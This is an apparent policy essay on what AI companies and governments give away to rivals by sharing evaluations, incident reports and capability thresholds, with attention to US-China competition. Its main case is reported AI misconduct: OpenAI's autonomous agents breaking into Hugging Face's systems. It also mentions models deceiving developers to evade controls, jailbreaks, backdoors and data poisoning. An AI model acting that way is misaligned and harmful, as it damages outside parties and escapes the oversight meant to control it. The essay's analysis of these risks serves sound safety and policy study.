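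Bucknall and colleagues examined cooperation between rivals, chiefly the United States and China. They asked whether each kind of joint work could push forward the world's most advanced AI, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in the power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). They judged verification and protocols less challenging to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

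| Area of cooperation | Example | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see a data center's equipment and security, or a partner plants a backdoor | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what a company's safety policy should contain | A state pushes standards that suit its own companies | Less challenging |
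| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable AI, or tampers with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing models together for dangerous abilities | A partner learns elicitation methods or secrets, or compromises the models | More challenging |

Parts of a shared testing protocol fall on each side of this division. Rivals can agree to test whether models help with biological weapons, and on what a report should contain, without showing each other the questions or prompts. Choosing the right subject can also make much of the rest safer to share. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing tests for false or biased answers, research into why tests give unreliable results, or general testing software such as the British institute's Inspect. They also mention early experiments in which testers ran an evaluation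 without exposing the test data.

Cold War precedents suggest that rivals can share safety methods without sharing military secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Elicitation methods are harder to share safely, because a prompt that reveals a danger may also make the model more useful.

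Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on reasoned judgments. They did not measure how much a rival would gain from any kind of sharing, and they left the benefits to later work. Their case is strongest where they distinguish agreeing on a procedure from handing over its contents. If American companies agreed to keep the contents confidential, a Chinese competitor would gain little unless somebody stole them. Publishing the same elicitation methods would not change the signatories' own speed but might raise the competitor's, and nobody could take the methods back if the agreement later collapsed.

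### Safety in parallel

Some sharing with China may be worth the loss. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and experts would exchange limited information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce them. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required.

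Sheehan thinks methods of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two sides could exchange, though he accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it. He would judge each technique by how much it improves a model's safety compared with its capabilities. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where the details are too sensitive to share, the experts could discuss their general approach instead.

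Sharing a technique reduces the American lead when American companies already use it and their Chinese competitors do not, which is the more likely case while American safety research is ahead. If the technique is new to both countries and both adopt it, both gain the same 2%. Sheehan expects some breakthroughs to come from China, and sharing those would help American companies catch up.

His approach also weakens the free-rider problem, because neither country makes its testing conditional on the other's. In Gan's game, a country that pauses alone loses its share of control, but one that takes a few days to test loses hardly any, so it may have good reason to test even if its rival does not. The same reasoning would not justify a long pause.

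The argument for exchanging testing protocols is stronger than the political support for it. After their summit in Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, which Sheehan wants Washington to use without trading chip controls for safety promises. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Americans can still improve their own tests under Sheehan's plan, but without an exchange they would know less about what Chinese developers were testing for.

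### Cheap because it constrains little?

China's experience suggests that a country can require testing without losing much ground to competitors. Sheehan writes that over four years Beijing has built the world's most extensive AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. This is evidence against the idea that any compulsory test would cripple American companies. It also means that some competitors outside an American agreement already have testing burdens of their own. It is weaker evidence about tests for biological or loss-of-control dangers, since the early Chinese rules dealt mainly with what AI could put online. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, either.

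Skeptics of voluntary testing argue that it gives away little because a test that cannot block a release changes little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before METR's team moved in, so he was judging the plan, not its results. The later arrangement still does not answer his point about authority, because METR can publish its findings but cannot stop a release.

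OpenAI's record shows that a warning can achieve little by itself. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better tests would have given those executives more warnings, which they could still have ignored.

Publishing the findings does put some pressure on a company, because customers, investors and legislators can read them. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing, among five principles for legislation that also include speed limits and pacing. Evaluators matter to his plan partly because they could verify that companies were keeping to an agreed pace, so testing would help enforce terms that give away far more than the tests do.

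Suppose a failed test holds up a model's release, one model in five fails, and each failure takes three months to fix. The average delay is then about 18 days per model, on top of the time for the tests themselves. If fixing the problem also stops work on the next model, the delays accumulate with every failure. The same tests could therefore set a company back a few days or use up much of its lead, depending on what it has promised to do when a model fails.

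## What does sharing incidents and vulnerabilities give away?

Reporting a danger found in a test or after an accident takes little time, so it barely slows signatories down. The report California requires after a serious incident, for example, needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and a note on whether it involved internal use of a model. Signatories could lose ground, though, if outsiders learn something that speeds them up.

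Whether sharing incidents and vulnerabilities helps foreign competitors depends mostly on what is shared. Suppose a laboratory discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. While the jailbreak still works, anyone who hears of it can misuse the model. Once the laboratory has fixed it, publishing it lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness. A Chinese developer that fixes the weakness has a safer model but not a more capable one. Much the same is true of reports of failures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer can revise its safety policy in response to risks that another developer has found.

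News of a new ability can help competitors, because a rival that knows something is possible can spend money on it with less fear of a dead end. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. According to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft then investigated whether someone had extracted data from American models without permission, so it is hard to tell how much DeepSeek gained just from knowing that such a model was possible. A description of OpenAI's training method would have helped DeepSeek more.

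### Between companies

The narrowest audience is a group of companies that have agreed to keep each other's secrets. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI companies support, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include any Chinese company or xAI, which later signed the White House Accord.

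Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information, which only members receive:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, including who the attackers are and how they work.
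- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control.

Capabilities of concern are the sensitive category of shared information. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that an unreleased model can do something alarming, OpenAI learns about the ability as well as the danger. The agreement therefore lets recipients use shared information for only nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or generating training data that closes a known safety gap. This limit is hard to enforce, because a researcher who has read that a rival's model can do something cannot forget it when planning the next model. But if the information is misused this way between two American companies, the country's position doesn't change. A foreign competitor gains only if someone passes the information on or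 steals it.

Members seem to use the channel. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that companies had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no counts and no examples of a danger averted, and Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had already complained that details of the agreement's use were unclear. A members-only channel requires some secrecy, because working jailbreaks would help attackers, and the Forum says it wants to share some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

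The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, but they don't all need the same material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tiers for the results of biological tests, which are results for the public, results for trusted networks of experts and results a company should keep to itself. The Forum could admit a foreign company to a less restricted tier without opening the rest.

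### Pooling evidence of copying

Some sharing helps American companies win back ground from foreign competitors. In April 2026, Roya News reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaks their terms of use. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part and pointed to its earlier memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. In May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a similar charge from the White House, a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to steal frontier AI.

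Sharing incidents helps because each company sees only its own traffic. A thousand accounts that ask Claude an odd series of questions may look like ordinary customers to Anthropic, but they would look more suspicious if Anthropic knew that Google had just blocked the same payment details or seen the same pattern of requests. Cybersecurity firms exchange data about attackers for this reason.

The gain could be larger than it sounds because it grows every month. Suppose that distillation accounts for a fifth of an outsider's speed and that pooling blocks a quarter of that distillation. The outsider then moves at 0.95 of its former speed, and the signatories' lead grows by 0.05 months every month, or a little over half a month a year. After 20 months, that would make up for everything the signatories gave up under the 30-day release wait in the earlier example. Both shares are invented, and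 the companies have published no clear evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Copiers will also adapt by spreading their requests more thinly or using open-weight models instead. Still, pooling fairly clearly helps the signatories. Publishing the detection methods would reverse the effect, because copiers could then learn how to avoid them.

### Reports to regulators

Governments can require companies to file reports they would rather not share. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law.

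The California reports give outsiders very little. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary, but it may include only anonymous, combined information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. A competitor might learn from the summary, for example, that three serious incidents happened in a year, but not where or why.

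Another part of the law creates a more valuable target for spies. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These models are often more capable than anything on sale. The law restricts access to staff who need to know, but a single office will eventually hold risk summaries on the unreleased work of several leading laboratories.

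So far, the bigger problem with these laws is that they collect so little. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that all three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met all of these conditions. On August 10, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

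Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected abilities and security failures even when nobody gets hurt, and to include more detail in each report. They also want regulators to share the reports with federal agencies and allied governments. These reports would give away more if they leaked, particularly those about unexpected abilities. They accept that the laws would need clear confidentiality rules, and they suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. Their strongest argument for wider sharing is that most of the cost comes from producing the information, so an unread report costs nearly as much as one that somebody uses. That is true of compliance costs, but the risk of a leak rises with every reader.

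*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine systems from safety-critical industries. They differ in who receives reports, whether people must report near misses and whether the reporter stays anonymous. In AI, anonymity also matters because leaving the company's name out of a report hides which laboratory has the unusually capable model.

### The Hugging Face disclosures

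No law required OpenAI to tell the public about the Hugging Face incident, yet it became the most thoroughly documented AI accident so far. The disclosures came out over six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems; nobody yet knew whose |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one |
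| July 27 | Hugging Face | A 23-page technical timeline, with code |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype, which it had since shut off from researchers |
| August 5 | OpenAI | A conference talk on how the agents had worked together |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | A 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis |

The lessons for defenders were published first. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the holes the attacker used, and it advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI (2026) said its models had found a flaw in another company's software and that it had reported the flaw to that company. A foreign laboratory could use all of this to protect its own systems, but not to improve its models.

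Competitors wanted more information. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said the entire industry needed to prepare for more such incidents (Fortune, 2026). Penligent, a security firm, listed eight things that OpenAI had not disclosed, including which models took part and what task they had. These details would help other companies prepare, and a few would also help a company trying to build a similar model.

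The August report gave away some information of this kind. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had let the models reason for far longer than its customers can, and that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. A rival could infer that large reasoning budgets bring out abilities that ordinary use does not show. Rivals also learned in July that OpenAI had a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither point was much of a surprise, because developers already knew that longer reasoning helps, and the UK AI Security Institute had published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills.

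OpenAI withheld what would have helped a rival most. Its report omits the agents' prompt and contains no code. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, with METR and Redwood Research, which published an analysis. Publishing the findings but giving the raw evidence only to a small group of outside researchers resembles the tiers that the Frontier Model Forum proposed for biology. Disclosure in this form can't have reduced OpenAI's technical lead by much, although nobody has measured what rivals learned.

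Chinese developers gained more in reputation than in knowledge. Hugging Face wrote that when it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified those models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. TechNode (2026) wrote that the story put Zhipu "in the spotlight". Within days, the state newspaper *China Daily* published *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), in which industry experts praised Chinese open models as reliable fallbacks. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that the case shows banning Chinese models could leave American companies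 less able to defend themselves.

This gain came through customers, and it resulted from how American companies had set their safeguards. Keeping the incident secret would have prevented the publicity without fixing the cause. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards, and it sent its feedback to the providers. The providers could fix much of the problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, as OpenAI did when it added Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

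OpenAI also said that it had tightened controls "at the cost of research velocity". That slowdown should not be counted against disclosure, because it came from the accident and would have happened even if the company had told nobody.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and that OpenAI now wants a stronger state law. Companies rarely volunteer information that would badly damage them, so this is some evidence that disclosure does them little harm. The evidence is weaker in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

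### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Signatories have the most to fear from sharing this information with a rival government. On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed the plan the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials had discussed early warnings of threats before the summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

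The announcements do not define an incident or specify who must report one or what a report must contain. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The United States therefore gives nothing away through the channel yet, and what it gives away later will depend on the messages that officials choose to send.

The Hugging Face case suggests a use for such a message. For five days after the first disclosure, the public did not know whose agents had attacked the company, and OpenAI did not find out until July 20. Had the target been a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A short message saying that a company's test had gone wrong and the company was stopping it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. It would not need to explain how the model worked.

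But Beijing would learn from even a short message that an American laboratory had a model able to carry out such an attack, perhaps months before the company meant to announce it. The more a message reveals about the model's capabilities, the better Chinese officials can judge how far behind they are.

### When rivals know where they stand

Knowing a rival's position can matter even if it teaches nobody how to build anything. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studies this with a model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$, and otherwise causes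 a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then worked out how much safety each team would choose if no team could do better by changing its own choice. The answer depends on what the teams know, and in every case $s$ stops at 1:

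- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(ne)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = c/(e(n-1)+1)$.
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team.

The table applies these formulas to two teams and gives the average chance of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
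|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more ($e = 1$, $\mu = 2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less ($e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. In the top row, a strong team that knows only its own strength can assume its rival is probably weaker, and so keep some precautions. Once it learns that the rival is close behind, it has to drop nearly all of them to stay ahead. But in the bottom row, going from private to public knowledge reduces the danger, because a team with a clear lead learns that it can take precautions and still stay ahead.

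Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager make the same distinction more directly in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that rivals may compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may cut back on safety to win when they learn that they are close. American and Chinese models are a few months apart, so the second effect seems more worrying. But both sides already know roughly where they stand from public test scores, so an incident report adds to the danger mainly when it concerns unreleased models.

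The model also leaves out the main benefit of reporting incidents, which is that developers can learn they have misjudged their risks. Its teams know exactly how much risk they run at each level of safety, whereas real developers often have to guess. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company until days after the attack ended. A developer that reads about such a failure may decide that its own precautions are too weak, wherever it stands in the race. An incident report can give that warning without revealing the size of the training run, the AI system's test scores or how far ahead its owner is.

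## What do common capability thresholds give away?

Under a capability threshold, signatories agree in advance on a dangerous ability, a way to tell whether a model has it, and what a developer must do if it does, which can range from adding safeguards to halting completely. If no model ever develops the ability, signatories lose only the time and money they spend on testing.

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, covers models that could significantly help people with about an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responds with protections, including filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and precautions against theft. It can keep selling a model that crosses the threshold as long as the protections hold. Anthropic's *Responsible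 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a much stricter commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Some abilities are much harder to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and making two years' progress in one would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

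### A conditional cost

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a threshold forces signatories to stop for three months. On average, they would lose 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months of their lead a year. Under the standing rule to develop at 80% of full speed, they would lose 2.4 months a year, four times as much. By the earlier formula, copying by outsiders would shrink both losses in the same proportion.

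The average loss is 0.6 months a year, but the signatories lose nothing in four years out of five and half of a six-month lead in the fifth. The chance of a halt will probably rise above 20%, because better models come closer to every threshold on the list. Halts could also last longer, since a halt that ends only when a developer can show that its safeguards work has no fixed length. If one halt in four lasted a year, the average loss would rise to 1.05 months a year.

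Companies' self-imposed halts in 2026 each lasted less than three months. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). If every American company stopped for eleven days, they would lose about a third of a month of their lead over foreign competitors.

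Added safeguards can delay a company as much as a short halt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The company was rewriting its rules after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. If the overhead applied to all of a company's computing, it would amount to a one-off delay of one to two months, using the conversion applied earlier to Alexander's estimate.

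### Why the leader stops first

When the signatories are ahead, a common capability threshold binds them first because they reach it first. Suppose they are six months ahead when they cross a threshold and halt for three months. Outsiders keep working, and the lead falls to three months. If the outsiders had signed too, they would also halt for three months on reaching the threshold, which would restore the lead to six. Outsiders who have not signed don't have to halt, so the lead stays at three months.

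Even an outsider that kept the same rule might not restore all of the lead the signatories lost. The leaders spend their halt working out how to make the capability safe, and an outsider that reaches it later can use what they publish. If the outsider needs only one month to install safeguards that took the signatories three, the lead recovers to only four months.

How soon outsiders reach a threshold depends on the ability it covers. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking, so a halt of more than four months over hacking skills could let a Chinese developer cross that threshold first. Outsiders that rely on copying would take longer, because a halt leaves them less to copy. For example, an outsider that starts six months behind and gets half its speed from copying would slow down during a three-month halt and cross after seven and a half months instead of six.

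Safeguards against misuse lose much of their value once an outsider publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and no comparable protection, because someone Claude refuses to help with a pathogen can download that model instead. Governments would still have had a few months to prepare before its release. Safeguards against loss of control keep more of their value because they stop a signatory's own model from doing harm, whatever outsiders' models do.

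Competitors outside the agreement also raise the cost of safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers near the automated-research threshold protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so they would need less security as more of the dangerous competitors signed.

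### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop together in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
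4. Developers analyze the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop. The loosest relies on voluntary pauses and public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. The strictest is a law that requires both the tests and the pause.

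Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees such a pause as a way to gain time for investigation and avoid escalation, though he warns that fear of antitrust law may keep companies from cooperating. The scheme deals well with free-riding among American companies, because none can use another's halt to overtake it. But it lets foreign competitors gain more ground, because under the third step the domestic rivals that could have kept the country's lead also stop.

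If five companies each had a 20% yearly chance of failing, and every failure set off a separate three-month halt for all of them, the signatories would lose an average of three months a year, compared with 2.4 months if they ran at 80% of full speed. Failures would probably cluster, though, since rival models tend to gain the same abilities at about the same time and one set of precautions could serve every company. If all five failures coincided, the average would return to 0.6 months. The scheme also pauses only related work, so other research could continue.

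None of the four versions reaches foreign companies automatically. A law would bind even American developers who refused to sign, but it would not apply abroad. Public pressure in the United States would probably have little effect on a laboratory in Hangzhou. An auditor that both sides trusted could in principle test models in both countries, if their governments allowed it.

### How far outside are the outsiders?

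Some foreign companies have already accepted thresholds on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organized. The companies agreed to define levels of intolerable risk, to plan what they would do if a model approached those levels and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them. Signatories from outside the United States included Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates).

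*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments instead. Singer found strong similarities between the two texts, including some identical wording. Both sets of signatories promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build teams responsible for safety.

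The Seoul Commitments center on red lines and on what a company will do after crossing one, while the Chinese commitments go further on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Chinese developers had therefore accepted much of the testing but not the promise to stop, which is the part that could slow them down.

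Chinese companies might still face binding rules later. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced their commitments, and the industry alliance behind those commitments had drawn up a similar pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If Beijing turned the new commitments into law, Chinese companies would be bound more tightly than the Seoul signatories, whose promises are voluntary. But the law would require them only to test and disclose, unless the government also added thresholds.

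### Clauses that depend on rivals

American developers have been reluctant to promise to halt regardless of what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and the rewrite that Constantin reported began that summer.

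Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic went further and removed its promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy matched each level of ability with safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it lacked them. Semafor reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after saying, on February 10, 2026, that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

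The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following by itself. It also includes three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
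| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, delaying as needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Americans worry about with China. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases like this but does not promise to.

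The argument for letting a company resume development when an outsider catches up starts from the free-rider problem. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. Such a clause can also make a strict threshold easier to accept, because a company risks less by signing if it knows it may resume. Under Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads, the company can lose its advantage but need not fall behind. That protection depends on how accurately Anthropic estimates its lead, and evaluators' estimates differ by months.

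Critics can reply that companies are likely to use the exception routinely. OpenAI's wording covers any frontier developer, so one careless release, including an open-weight model from China, could justify a review of OpenAI's safeguards. If every company had the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them, and each company that relaxed would give the others another reason to follow. The companies also judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. Anthropic's own account strengthens this objection. The company concedes that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before any rival had exploited it.

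Both companies have some checks on misuse. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, which would at least expose the decision to criticism. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve a decision to go ahead if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in it. These checks may discourage a company from inventing an excuse, but they would do little if a Chinese developer really had released a dangerous model.

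Amodei also gives a reason for a company to hold back without waiting for its rivals. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. This could spread restraint among American laboratories that compete for the same people. It is a much weaker reason to expect restraint from Chinese developers, who mostly hire from a different pool and answer to a different government.

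OpenAI proposes common thresholds in a document that Altman and Brockman signed. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and at each limit they would have to show adequate safeguards before going on. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and suggested using it to help judge when a model reaches a threshold. A common measure would make it harder for a company to decide for itself that it has not reached a threshold, but it would also show rivals how quickly the company is improving. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

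### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share-sale documents that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its reason, "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in a report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

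In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the policy requires a factor of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. If a three-month halt had depended on that judgment, half of a six-month lead would have depended on a difference too small for anyone to measure reliably.

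Outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Signatories to a common threshold would need to trust one another's measurements. If they had to share this evidence to earn that trust, they would also be sharing clues about how to speed up AI research.

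Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy called for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development, AI searches of those logs for threats from staff or the models themselves, and systematic tests for dangerous tendencies in Claude. It also called for internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them, and for reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent expert. For the industry, Anthropic recommended much more, including security that could withstand leading states and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around.

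The promises to delay probably did not apply either. OpenAI had announced its own automated research intern in September, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would also have needed strong evidence that any competitor that was close had contained the risk. Anthropic said in the November 10 filing it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

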